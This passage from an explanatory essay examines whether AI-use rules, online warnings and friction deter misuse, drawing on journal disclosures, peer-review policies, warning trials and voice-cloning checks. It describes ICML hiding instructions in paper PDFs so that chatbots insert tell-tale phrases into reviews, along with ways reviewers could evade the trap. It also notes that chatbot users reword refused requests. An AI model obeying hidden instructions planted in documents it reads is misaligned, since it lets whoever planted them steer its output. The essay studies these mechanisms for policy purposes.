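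Disclosure is the better test, because it is what the journals asked for. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI for writing, about one in a thousand. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, but even then they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. Two thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with a policy. About 70% of journals had one, so this is roughly what one would expect if the policies had no effect on disclosure. The comparison is crude, because journals publish very different numbers of papers.

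The figures look worse than the truth for several reasons. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals collect them in a cover letter or through the submission system. They didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some papers may have been in press before the rule existed. Authors may also have honestly thought that light editing didn't count. Even so, it would take many such cases to raise a disclosure rate of one in a thousand to a respectable level. An author who kept quiet risked almost nothing, because a journal has no reliable way to prove that AI helped with a paragraph, while an author who disclosed might make an editor suspicious.

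### A promise with a trap behind it

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) introduced its rule under much better conditions. It is one of the largest conferences in the field and received 24,661 papers in 2026. Researchers review the papers, many of them as a condition of submitting their own. For 2026, ICML wrote two policies on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. The strict policy banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

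Everyone under the ban had either asked for it or said that they would accept either policy. The reviewing site displayed the assigned policy and repeated it on each paper, which made it much harder to miss than a page of terms. ICML had also warned reviewers that it might reject their own papers if they broke the rule. The organisers were fairly optimistic about compliance. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) describe a small survey of past reviewers which suggested that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", though they advise readers to take it "with a giant grain of salt".

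To catch reviewers who broke the ban, ICML then hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that told any LLM to include two phrases in its review. The organisers picked the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. A person reading the PDF wouldn't normally see the instruction, but if a reviewer uploaded the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the review usually contained both phrases. Staff checked every match by hand, in case a reviewer had noticed the instruction and was commenting on it. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at about 1 in 10,000.

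Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they caught 506 reviewers who had written 795 reviews with the help of an LLM after agreeing not to use one. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers, who had been reviewing in return for submitting a paper. It also removed the 51 reviewers who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews, along with all of their reviews. The detection method was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

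The ban covered about 53,000 reviews, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), so the 795 reviews were 1.5% of the total.

The true number was certainly higher. The trap caught only reviewers who gave the whole PDF to a chatbot and kept its wording. It missed anyone who typed questions about the paper, rewrote the answer or removed the hidden instruction. Some models also ignored the instruction, but in tests most followed it more than 80% of the time, so correcting for that alone would raise the 795 to no more than about 1,000. Most of the undercount must come from people who used AI a little more carefully.

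Kim and colleagues provide two other measures, and the three give very different impressions:

| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy | Policies assigned at random? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Reviews containing the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% | No |
| Reviews that a detector did not class as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% | Yes |
| Reviewers who said they had used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% | No |

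The middle row is the most valuable because it comes closest to a proper trial of a rule on AI use. ICML randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either policy, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. The ban reduced the share of reviews with signs of AI from 64.6% to 51.8%, a relative drop of about a fifth. With samples of that size, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

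So the rule changed behaviour, but half of the reviews under a total ban still showed signs of AI. That figure probably overstates the violations, because detectors often mistake human text that an LLM has polished for text that an LLM wrote. The ban also allowed ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, some of which may leave similar traces. The survey understates the violations because, although anonymous, it was voluntary, and the organisers left out the people they had caught. The real rate of violation probably lies between the 22.5% who admitted it and the 51.8% that Pangram flagged, which most people would call "rampant".

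Both groups had a rule, and the permissive one was fairly demanding, so the figure of a fifth also doesn't measure the effect of having a rule rather than none. The volunteers had no strong preference about using AI, and people who strongly wanted to use it might have obeyed a ban less. The ban also came with the trap and the threat of rejection, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the promise and how much from fear.

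In the same survey, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive rules admitted to at least one forbidden use, compared with 22.5% of those under the total ban. Kim and colleagues found that workload and uncertainty about what was allowed often drove the violations. Reviewers had partly chosen their own policy, and keen users of AI would have chosen the permissive one, so the ban's clearer wording can't explain the whole difference. Still, "no LLMs" is much easier to remember than a rule that lets reviewers ask a chatbot to explain a paper but not to summarise it, and most usage policies are much closer to the second kind.

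The conference lost very little when reviewers obeyed the ban. Papers did about equally well under both policies. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and senior reviewers rated their quality slightly higher in one of two comparisons.

### What a real chance of being caught adds

The ICML figures give a rough estimate of a rule-breaker's risk of being caught. If AI played a part in between a fifth and a half of the 53,000 reviews under the ban, the organisers caught between 3% and 8% of those cases. For a reviewer who uploaded the PDF and pasted the result, the chance of being caught was nearer 80%. A reviewer who knew how the trap worked could therefore greatly reduce the risk and still use AI, just by rewriting the answer. Many may have done so, which would be the careful kind of restrictive deterrence described earlier. The 506 who were caught presumably hadn't heard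 about the trap, didn't believe it existed or didn't bother to rewrite the answer.

The penalty was severe by academic standards, since a rejected paper can represent months of work. It is less clear whether reviewers had it in mind. The same hidden phrases turned up in about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, where a match carried no penalty. The rate was about half as high where the penalty applied, but the threat may not have reduced careless use of AI by that much. Reviewers had largely sorted themselves into the two groups by their attitude to AI, and those under the permissive policy were allowed to upload the paper, so some of their matches may have come from legitimate polishing.

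A signed statement backed by a less certain check seems to have done worse. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, has a track for papers that argue a position, and in 2026 it required their authors to attest that they had used AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. According to NeurIPS (2026), the organisers then ran the 969 submissions through the detector Pangram. They rejected 178 and, for another 123, asked the authors to prove that they had done the substantial work themselves. Together these made up nearly a third of the submissions. Detector error is unlikely to explain much of this, because Pangram gave no high scores to papers from a 2022 conference, written before ChatGPT, and the organisers set their thresholds to avoid false accusations. Every author had to attest, so there is no comparison group. The statement may have deterred other people from submitting,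 but it clearly didn't deter everyone who should have hesitated to sign it.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) cites two plagiarism studies that also fit the idea that people respond when they expect both detection and a consequence. At the University of Botswana, warning students about the plagiarism checker Turnitin reduced plagiarism from 20.5% to 16.2%. Among medical students elsewhere, combining checking software with penalties coincided with a fall from 21% to 2% over successive year groups. The second result is weaker than it looks because the year groups may differ in other ways, but the difference between the two reductions is large. Copied text is also much easier to prove than AI text, because the checker can produce the original.

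Tabach's trial tested a threat of detection with no consequence attached. Twenty-one people, mostly from the researcher's own network, wrote short opinion pieces and could use a chatbot to do so. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text and record a score. In both groups, the typical text was almost entirely pasted from the chatbot. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy, the median was 0.953 with the notice and 0.978 without it. The warned writers spent longer on each piece, an average of 693 seconds against 571, and exchanged more messages with the chatbot. A few did not use it at all.

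Tabach then showed pairs of texts to 251 judges and asked which one a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time. Tabach calculates that chance alone would almost never produce this result, but the calculation treats 1,999 judgments as independent when they concern only 41 texts. One warned writer who never used the chatbot accounts for nearly half of the gap. The trial is too small to be conclusive. At most, it suggests that some people work harder to disguise their use of a chatbot when they are told about a detector and nothing else.

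Checking can also harm honest people. NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to its 2026 reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Sören Auer found one, assumed that the authors had planted it to cheat, and initially rejected their paper. Auer argues that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted reviews. Both could be right. If people keep a rule partly because they feel trusted, heavy checking could make them less likely to keep it when nobody is looking, but none of these studies measured that.

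### From peer review to serious misuse

Unlike a fraudster or someone making sexual pictures of a classmate, a reviewer who asks a chatbot for help can easily believe that no harm is done, particularly when colleagues under the other policy are allowed to do some of the same things. Breaking such rules is also common. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees reported using AI in ways that violated their organisation's policy. Guilt therefore does little to stop people, and many are close to indifferent between following the rules and breaking them. A modest threat or an explicit promise should have the most effect on these people.

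Conscience and the law already stop most people from serious misuse before any policy is involved. The few who remain want the result more, so a fall of a fifth among ordinary professionals is no basis for expecting the same among them. A clear rule might deter a student acting on a dare more effectively than it deterred people at ICML, because the harm to a classmate is much more obvious than the harm to a conference. A rule is unlikely to have any effect on someone who makes a living from scam messages.

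The threatened loss also differs. ICML knew its reviewers by name, and 398 of them had a paper to lose. A chatbot user who loses an account can often open another with a different email address, but the reviewers couldn't return under a new identity. Business customers are more like the reviewers in this respect, which supports Klyman's guess that they are the users most likely to comply.

A provider can detect misuse more easily than a conference can because it receives the user's request. ICML never saw what its reviewers typed into a chatbot and had to infer it from two odd phrases in the finished review. If a user sent OpenAI a photo of a classmate and an instruction to undress her, OpenAI could make detection far more likely than ICML did. But a user deciding whether to send that request doesn't know this, and won't learn it from an unread policy that leaves out how often anyone gets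 caught.

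## Warnings shown at the moment of a request

A provider can address the problem of unread policies by stating the rule at the moment someone breaks it. The largest published study of such a warning comes from a pornography site. Since February 2021, people in the United Kingdom who search Pornhub with words that suggest child sexual abuse material have seen a warning page. It refers them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline that a charity, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, runs for people worried about their own sexual behaviour. In March 2022 the site added a chatbot to the page. The chatbot gives prewritten answers, and most people reply by pressing buttons.

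### Millions of warnings on Pornhub

*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined data up to August 2023 from the site's owner, Aylo, and from the charities involved. The site had displayed the warning about 4.4 million times. Roughly one search in a thousand triggered it, and that share fell significantly between July 2021 and the summer of 2023. Over one twelve-month period, 2.2 million sessions included at least one warning, and in 82% of those the user made no further search that triggered it. Well under 1% continued through eight or more warnings.

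The site also switched the chatbot off from 6 July to 3 August 2023 but left the warning in place. Forbidden searches had made up 0.101% of all searches in July 2021, before the chatbot existed, and 0.080% in July 2022, when it was running. In July 2023, with the chatbot off, they made up 0.088%.

Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot received 1,656 requests for information about the charity's services and sent 490 visits to its website. The helpline identified 68 contacts from 46 people who mentioned the chatbot or the warning, or about one contact for every 40,000 times the chatbot appeared. Smith (2024) argues in *Chatbots and warning messages*, the foundation's own account of the project, that deterrence also includes people who stop without contacting anyone. This is a fair point, but it means the case for deterrence depends on the search data.

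Scanlan and colleagues conclude that the warning and chatbot reduced these searches. That may be true, but the data are not enough to establish it, because Aylo provided none from before the warning or from its first five months. If the warning deterred many people immediately, the drop came too early to appear in the data, and the later decline may have another cause. Aylo also constantly updates its list of forbidden search terms, as Smith explains, so what counted as a forbidden search changed during the study.

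An even bigger difficulty is that Pornhub blocks these searches as well as warning about them. People who get no results have a good reason not to repeat the search, so blocking without a warning might have produced much of the same pattern.

The 82% figure is also weak because it counts sessions, not people. Someone who searches on five evenings in a private browser window appears as five sessions, each with one warning and no repeat, and would be counted as five successes. Others may have gone to a different site, where Aylo couldn't see them.

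The number of warnings is uncertain. The total of 4.4 million includes Aylo's count of 2.2 million for the eighteen-month chatbot period, but the charity that operated the chatbot counted 2.8 million. A separate export from Aylo also shows 2.8 million, though it covers only twelve of those months.

The month without the chatbot is weak evidence too. The site had changed the wording of the warning twice in the previous two months, so the chatbot wasn't the only difference from July 2022. In the four weeks after the chatbot returned, the share of forbidden searches did not differ significantly from its level before the chatbot existed. Smith reports that the evaluators considered the period too short for a reliable analysis, though the same paper lists the rise in searches among its main findings.

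### What randomised trials found

Several of the same researchers have run trials that do have a comparison group. They built GetFit, a working fitness website aimed at young Australian men, and put fake adverts for pornography on it. They randomly sent men who clicked on an advert either straight to the entrance of a fake pornography site or to a full-screen warning first. They counted how many then clicked "enter", which only produced a maintenance notice. None of the men knew they were in an experiment.

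*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) reports the first trial, which advertised "barely legal" pornography, in which adult performers look very young. This was a legal substitute for child abuse material. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) reports the second, which offered free pornography to men who uploaded their own sexual picture of a woman. That is much closer to what the student in the earlier example wants to do. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, which again used "barely legal" material and tested offers of help.

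| Trial | Message | Men | Clicked "enter" |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | None | 100 | 73% |
| | Harm to viewers, or to the people shown | 139 | up to 62% |
| | Police may trace your IP address | 81 | about 50% |
| | This may be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| 2022 | None | 102 | 60% |
| | Sharing images of under-18s is a crime | 177 | 43% |
| | The same, with an animation of an arrest | 249 | 38% |
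| 2024 | None | 100 | about 75% |
| | Threat, with an image | 117 | 35% |
| | Offer of help | 120 | about 40% |
| | Offer of help, with an image | 137 | 47% |

These effects are large. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programmes, reviewed the first two trials and rated the warnings "effective". But the same team ran all three trials on the same decoy website, and the results probably overstate the effect of a warning's text.

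One reason is that the warned men had two chances to turn back and the others had only one. In the 2022 trial, 55% of the men who saw the text warning clicked past it, and 78% of those then entered the site. Among unwarned men who reached the entrance, 64% entered. So the whole effect occurred at the extra page, and the men who got past it were keener than average. Even a blank page would have made some of the men turn back. *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?*, a 2021 overview from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, notes that some experiments with online warnings show the comparison group a neutral message such as "the site is loading". Doing the same in this trial would have separated the effect of the warning from the effect of the interruption.

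The men also had little at stake. They had clicked on an advert on a fitness site, most of what they gave up was legal, and nobody uploaded a picture. The researchers couldn't see whether they went to another pornography site soon afterwards. The trials are good evidence about casual users but much weaker evidence about anyone else.

People who break into computers have usually made more of an effort. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up computers for intruders to attack and showed a warning banner on some of them. The first experiment had 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second had 3,768 on 502. The banner didn't make intruders leave immediately or come back less often, but it did shorten their visits, an effect called restrictive deterrence. The effect was weaker on computers with a lot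 of bandwidth that intruders attacked repeatedly over a long period, according to *David Maimon*, a summary of the research by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. NSCR found a similar pattern across several banner experiments, with mixed results for the number of intrusions and a clearer reduction in their length.

### Twitter's two kinds of warning

The largest trial took place on Twitter in early 2021. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, studied 219,052 people who had each written at least one reply that the company's software classified as offensive. When half of them tried to post such a reply, Twitter asked whether they wanted to review it first and let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway. The other half saw no prompt. Because the prompt made no threats and didn't block replies, this trial, unlike the Pornhub study, measures the effect of an interruption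 alone.

Over six weeks, people in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, compared with 6.20 in the other group, a reduction of 6.4%. They sent just as many replies overall.

People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers examined 100 of the revised replies and judged 37 to be less offensive, 60 equally offensive and 3 more offensive. In 18 of the 100, the writer had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The software that triggered the prompt also counted the offensive replies, so if some people learned to write insults that it missed, part of the 6.4% reduction reflects better disguise.

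The prompt also seems to have affected what people wrote later. In the prompted group, 4.3% fewer people went on to write a second offensive reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. These figures count replies as they were written, before any new prompt could appear, so they come closer to measuring deterrence than the cancellations do.

The unprompted group also helps in interpreting Pornhub's 82%. Of the people who wrote one offensive reply and saw no prompt, 62% didn't write another during the trial. With the prompt, the figure was 64%. If Twitter had published only the 64%, one prompt would have seemed to stop nearly two thirds of offenders, when almost all of them would have stopped anyway. Searching for abuse material is very different from insulting a stranger, so the share who would have stopped on Pornhub without a warning may be higher or lower. Without a comparison group, nobody knows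 how much of the 82% is due to the warning.

Twitter's prompt mentioned no penalty, but *Short of Suspension*, by Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, tested a warning that did. In the summer of 2020, the researchers identified 4,327 people who regularly used hateful language and followed one of 27 accounts that Twitter had just suspended. They sent a randomly chosen group of these people one public message each, which pointed out the suspension and warned that they could be suspended too. The messages came from accounts the researchers had created, each with about 100 followers, not from Twitter.

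In the following week, the share of hateful tweets fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7%, a relative drop of 10%. A typical person in the sample posted about 58 tweets a week, four of them hateful, so the warning prevented less than half a hateful tweet per person. The researchers found no effect over a month. They identified hateful tweets with a word list, so a switch to coded language would have looked like an improvement.

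The two Twitter trials measured ordinary behaviour on a real platform and found effects of 6% to 10%. The decoy trials cut entry to the site by 15% to about 50%. The difference probably comes less from the wording than from what people were giving up. Young men on a fitness site lost a bit of entertainment they hadn't been looking for, while an angry person on Twitter wanted to say something specific to a particular person.

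### Threats, facts, norms and offers of help

The charity behind the Pornhub warning tries to include four messages each time: viewing sexual images of children is a crime, it harms children, it has consequences for the viewer and their family, and anonymous help is available. According to Smith, the charity developed these messages through research with arrested offenders, in the hope that at least one would affect each reader. Combining them is sensible for a charity, but makes it impossible to tell which message works.

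The decoy trials allow a better comparison, because all the warned men in a trial saw an extra page. In 2021, messages about the police and the law did better than messages about harm, but each group had between 65 and 99 men, so even the widest gap could be due to chance. In 2024, the threat did slightly better than the offers of help, though an offer without a picture did nearly as well as the threat. Pictures and animation made no reliable difference in either of the later trials.

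Yildirim and colleagues wrote six versions of their warning to test three ideas from deterrence research: that a threat works better if the penalty seems more severe, the threat more credible, or the sender more legitimate. None of the planned comparisons found a clear difference. The version designed to seem most legitimate had the largest effect, perhaps 15% to 20%. The two versions about how bad it would be to lose an account had the smallest effects, and neither was distinguishable from no effect. This fits the earlier finding that the severity of a penalty matters less than people expect, but the differences are too small to prove much.

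There is less evidence on appeals to norms. Katsaros and colleagues cite a 2019 trial by J. Nathan Matias on Reddit's science forum, in which displaying the community's rules at the top of discussions increased compliance among newcomers. Those newcomers may not have known the rules, whereas everyone who searches for child abuse material presumably knows that it is forbidden. Stating a rule is therefore likely to help most where people are unsure what is allowed, as they often are about using AI for coursework.

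A threat also has to be believable. Prichard and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which teenagers rated the warning "police may be called" as less effective than adults did, possibly because the teenagers understood the technology well enough to doubt it. Prichard and colleagues' own 2022 message avoided this problem by stating only what the law says. An AI company could do the same with a sentence such as "We close accounts that make sexual images of real people without consent", if that were true.

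Taken together, the trials suggest that the presence of a warning matters more than its wording. Deterrence doesn't easily explain this, because if fear were the main cause, threats should clearly beat offers of help. Removing excuses doesn't explain the results well either, since messages about victims should then have done well in 2021, and they seem to have done worst. Yildirim and colleagues raise a third possibility, that a warning makes people pause and think about what they are doing. The results of Twitter's prompt, which only asked people to look again, are consistent with this. None of the trials can show which explanation is right. The decoy researchers recorded nothing about the men except their IP addresses, so they couldn't ask whether anyone was afraid.

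Visibility and effort also seem to matter. Epstein and Zankich (2022), in *The surprising power of a click requirement*, showed 1,500 people different warnings about a survey, then asked whether they had behaved in various inappropriate ways. People admitted to less after strong warnings than after weak ones, and both kinds had a larger effect when people had to click to continue. A common form of terms-of-service notice had no effect. The study measured what people admitted, not what they did, so a stern warning in a chat product might mainly lead users to stop explaining why they want something.

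### When a warning wears off or backfires

People respond less to a message the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. On Twitter, people cancelled 11% of their replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. Frequent offenders responded to their first prompt in much the same way as people who only ever received one, but they became harder to influence once the prompt was no longer new.

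On Pornhub, requests to the chatbot for information fell faster than the number of times the chatbot appeared, and its impact diminished most noticeably after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that the same people were seeing the same page again, and they recommend changing its appearance periodically. *Adopting a user-centred design approach for the development of on-device technology* describes the design of an app that blocks child abuse material. Some of the people consulted asked to be able to change the app's messages so that they wouldn't go "numb" to them. Smith, by contrast, argues that repetition makes a message more likely to sink in eventually, but the Twitter figures don't support that, at least over six weeks.

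Rewording a warning may help if users have become habituated to it, but it won't help if they have learned that its threat is empty. Twitter's prompt made no threat, so disbelief can't explain why it lost its effect.

A warning can also provoke defiance, where people do more of something because they were told not to. For example, three of the 100 edited tweets were nastier than the originals. Some people swore at the Pornhub chatbot, and others rang the helpline just to demand that it remove the warning. But no trial showed signs that defiance outweighed deterrence. Yildirim and colleagues looked for such a backlash and found none, though they caution that people might react differently to a warning from Twitter than to one from an unknown user.

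Some offenders read warnings and continue. Bailey, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, interviewed people whom the police had arrested over such images. Most had never come across a warning online, and those who had either closed the page or ignored the warning. One recalled seeing messages about illegal images and added, "I carried on." The police don't arrest people whom a warning has stopped, so these interviews can't show how often warnings fail.

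Warnings can also frighten people they are not aimed at. Smith describes a man who called the helpline twice after seeing the Pornhub warning. He said he had been looking only for legal pornography about domination between adults, and his fear of prosecution affected his sleep and appetite. Other callers worried that they were on a watch list. A provider that warns about ambiguous requests should expect to frighten some users who have done nothing wrong, and they may be the most alarmed.

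A warning may even prompt misuse by people who had not thought of it. If an image editor tells every user not to undress people in photos, some will learn from the notice that the editor might be able to do this. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 users would have asked for such a picture, and that the notice deters 20 of them. If more than 20 of the other 9,900 users, or about one in 500, try it because of the notice, the notice increases misuse. None of the trials measured this effect, so nobody knows whether one in 500 is realistic.

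The risk that a warning will give people the idea of misuse depends heavily on who sees it. Pornhub and Twitter warned only people who had already typed something forbidden, so their warnings gave nobody else the idea. A public announcement, like X's threat against people who made illegal images with its chatbot Grok, also reaches people who had never thought of making them. For requests that a provider can recognise, a warning at the moment of the request is therefore safer than a standing notice.

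### Whether the results carry over to a private chat

No published trial appears to have randomly shown a warning to some users of an AI chatbot or image generator and counted their harmful requests. The closest experiments, on crowd workers and on writers who saw a notice about an AI detector, did not concern harmful requests. The Pornhub chatbot delivered the warning but couldn't have produced the forbidden material, so it wasn't such a trial either. Any estimate for AI products therefore has to come from the other platforms, and how well it applies depends on how similar the situations are.

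A chat product can warn people just as they are about to act, as the decoy trials and Twitter did, because it receives the whole request before it produces anything. Such a warning is better timed than the banners on attacked computers, which intruders saw only after they had got in.

The privacy of a chat is a weak objection to applying these findings to chatbots. Some of the restraint on Twitter may have come from the thought of other people reading the reply, but many of the men on the decoy site turned back even though they thought they were alone. It is unclear whether people feel more or less private when they talk to a chatbot than when they browse a pornography site.

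Recognising the request is harder. Before the Twitter trial, independent raters agreed that 95% of a sample of flagged replies were toxic. A provider could probably recognise the student's request about as reliably from the photo and instruction, but not a fraudster's request for a polite letter about an invoice. If it warned about every such letter, nearly all the warnings would go to honest people, who would soon stop reading them. The trials are therefore of little use for fraud and influence operations, because the provider often wouldn't know when to show the warning.

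Warnings are also less novel to chat users, who already see a standing notice about mistakes and get refusals and cautions from the model itself, some of them in response to harmless questions. A warning about misuse would have to stand out from all of these. The decoy warnings filled the screen and appeared once, to men who had never seen anything like them on that site. Their effect is therefore probably close to the best a provider could hope for from a first warning, and a poor predictor of how well later warnings would work.

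People on Pornhub and the decoy site could also give up the forbidden material without losing much. Most Pornhub users whose sessions began with a forbidden search went on to watch other videos after the warning. Some AI users are in the same position, such as a bored teenager testing what an image generator will draw, but a student who wants a picture of a particular classmate is not, because no legal picture would be a substitute.

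The ease of rewording a request may be the most important difference between chatbots and these earlier platforms. On Pornhub, a forbidden search term stays forbidden no matter how often someone types it. On Twitter, people could get past the software with a few asterisks, and some tried. A chatbot accepts any phrasing, and the user can argue with it, claim a good reason or split the request into innocent-looking parts. If a warning comes with a refusal, a determined user learns that this wording failed and can try another within seconds.

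## Friction: tick-boxes, identity checks and waiting

Rewording a refused request is easy because the second attempt is no harder than the first. Providers can make attempts harder by adding friction, such as a delay, a charge or an identity check. Friction differs from a warning because it burdens even users who already know the rule. It is also less restrictive than a refusal, since anyone willing to wait ten seconds, pay $5 or show a passport can still proceed.

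In the formula for deterrence, a person holds back when the expected penalty and their own discomfort outweigh the gain. Friction adds a cost, c, to that side:

c + p × L + M > G

Users face the friction, c, on every attempt, whether or not anyone catches them, so its effect doesn't depend on a threat that people may see through. But honest users face it too, which limits how much a provider can add. A company can't charge everyone $50 a picture to deter forbidden ones, though it can threaten to close the accounts of people who make them without troubling its other customers.

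A delay deters misuse mainly because G can shrink while the person waits. Someone who is angry, or who has just accepted a dare, may badly want a picture at midnight but lose interest by morning. A delay is unlikely to deter someone who makes a living from scam messages, because they will want the messages just as much the next day.

An identity check takes only a few minutes, so its c is small, but it changes p and L. In the earlier example, the loss from a ban was only 2 instead of 50 because the user could open a new account with a fresh email address. If the provider ties accounts to passports, the banned user can't easily return, and the loss goes back to 50. With a 1-in-5 chance of a ban, the expected loss rises from 0.4 to 10, as much as the picture was worth. The user may also think it more likely that the police could find them.

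The effect of friction depends on how often users face it. Suppose a sign-up check imposes a burden of 10 units in effort and lost privacy. That cancels the whole gain for someone who wants a single picture they value at 10 units, but it adds only about 0.03 units per request for someone who goes on to make 300 forbidden requests. Friction at sign-up therefore weighs most on people who want to use the system only once.

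### Smaller packets of paracetamol

The best-known evidence on small obstacles comes from medicine. In September 1998, the United Kingdom limited packets of the painkiller paracetamol to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies to reduce deaths from overdoses. Retailers also agreed not to sell more than 32 tablets at a time. These limits added friction, but people could still buy more at a second shop.

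In England and Wales, deaths from paracetamol poisoning fell by 27%, from an average of 212 a year in the six years before the pack-size limits to 154 a year in the six years after. In *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (2007), Morgan and colleagues compared this drop with trends in other fatal poisonings and found little evidence that the limits had caused it. Buckley and Gunnell remark in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (2007) that readers "could be forgiven for being puzzled" by this.

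Later research is more favourable, though not uniformly. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* links the limits to fewer deaths in both the short and longer term. According to *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol in the United Kingdom*, which compares Britain with Ireland, people in England and Wales also seem to have taken smaller overdoses, but there were no such benefits in Scotland. Ireland set stricter limits in 2001, allowing one packet per purchase, and calls to its poisons centre suggested smaller overdoses over the next two years.

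Overdoses remain very common. The English study estimates that 36,000 people a year make about 50,000 hospital visits after overdosing on paracetamol alone. So the limits may have made overdoses less dangerous without making them rare, much as some offenders cut back instead of stopping.

In earlier interviews that the English study describes, most people had thought about the overdose only briefly, and they had often taken tablets they already had at home. If the obstacle helped them, it did so by leaving fewer tablets in the house when the impulse came, rather than by giving the impulse time to pass at the shop counter.

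For AI products, this means that an identity check at sign-up can't slow down an impulse tonight if the person signed up for an image editor a year ago and already has access. A delay on each sensitive edit, or a low daily limit on such edits, would be much closer to the smaller packet.

The political scientist Margaret Roberts makes a related argument about the Chinese internet in *Censored* (2018). People in China could reach many blocked sites with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, but most didn't bother. The inconvenience was enough to deter people who had no strong wish to read those sites. It worked less well when the authorities suddenly blocked something people used every day. Roberts and William Hobbs found that after China blocked Instagram in 2014, many of its users got VPNs, which also let them reach other blocked sites. By that logic,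 a provider should add friction to a risky feature at launch, before users rely on it and have a reason to learn how to get around the friction.

The evidence on censorship and overdoses is only distantly related to AI misuse. The trial in which disabling copy-paste reduced AI use among crowd workers is more relevant. All of this evidence concerns obstacles that people could get past with modest effort, and in each case many did.

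### A box that says the speaker agreed

Voice-cloning software copies a person's voice from a short recording. It has legitimate uses, such as dubbing films, but scammers can also use it to impersonate someone and ask their grandparents for money. In March 2025 the American nonprofit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning services. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each service, using publicly available audio.

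Four of the six asked only for a tick in a box, or a similar statement that the user had the right to clone the voice, as Brookman (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, told a Senate committee on behalf of Consumer Reports. NBC Miami adds the prices and describes what the testers did at the other two:

| Service | Proof of consent | Price of a clone | What the testers found |
|---|---|---:|---|
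| Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A tick or similar statement | Free | Easy to clone the voice |
| ElevenLabs | A tick or similar statement | $5 | Easy to clone the voice |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded live | $1 | They played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | A spoken consent statement | Free | Hard to fake without a clone from another service |

Brookman lists Resemble AI among the firms with a real safeguard because it made cloning more difficult, but NBC Miami includes it among five firms whose safeguards are easily bypassed. Even Descript's check was easy to get round, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

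The assessment shows that a tick-box can't stop a person who is willing to lie, but not how many people it deters, because the testers had set out to get through. None of the six services appears to have published a randomised trial measuring this. Since some honesty oaths make people slightly more honest, a few users might well hesitate at a well-worded box.

The existing tick-boxes could be better worded. Lovo's terms of service required the "written consent, release, and/or permission" of everyone whose voice a user cloned, according to Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*, but its cloning page asked users only to confirm that they had the "required rights or permissions". Someone who has downloaded a public video can tick that box in good faith. Users without consent would be much more likely to notice they were lying if the box said "The person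 speaking has agreed to let me clone their voice".

Descript's check is better designed because it is harder for dishonest users than for honest ones. Recording a consent statement takes a minute if the speaker is in the room, but otherwise the user has to find a way to fake it. Most friction lacks this advantage. A ten-second delay, for example, is as annoying to honest users as to dishonest ones.

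A user can get around Descript's check by cloning the voice at a service that only requires users to tick a box, making the clone read out the consent statement, and giving the recording to Descript. A company's consent check is therefore less effective when its competitors have weaker ones. Few people would use this workaround, since they would already have their clone. Michigan Public (2024) reports that in an earlier test with the voices of eight politicians, ElevenLabs blocked the American and British ones, but five other tools were more permissive.

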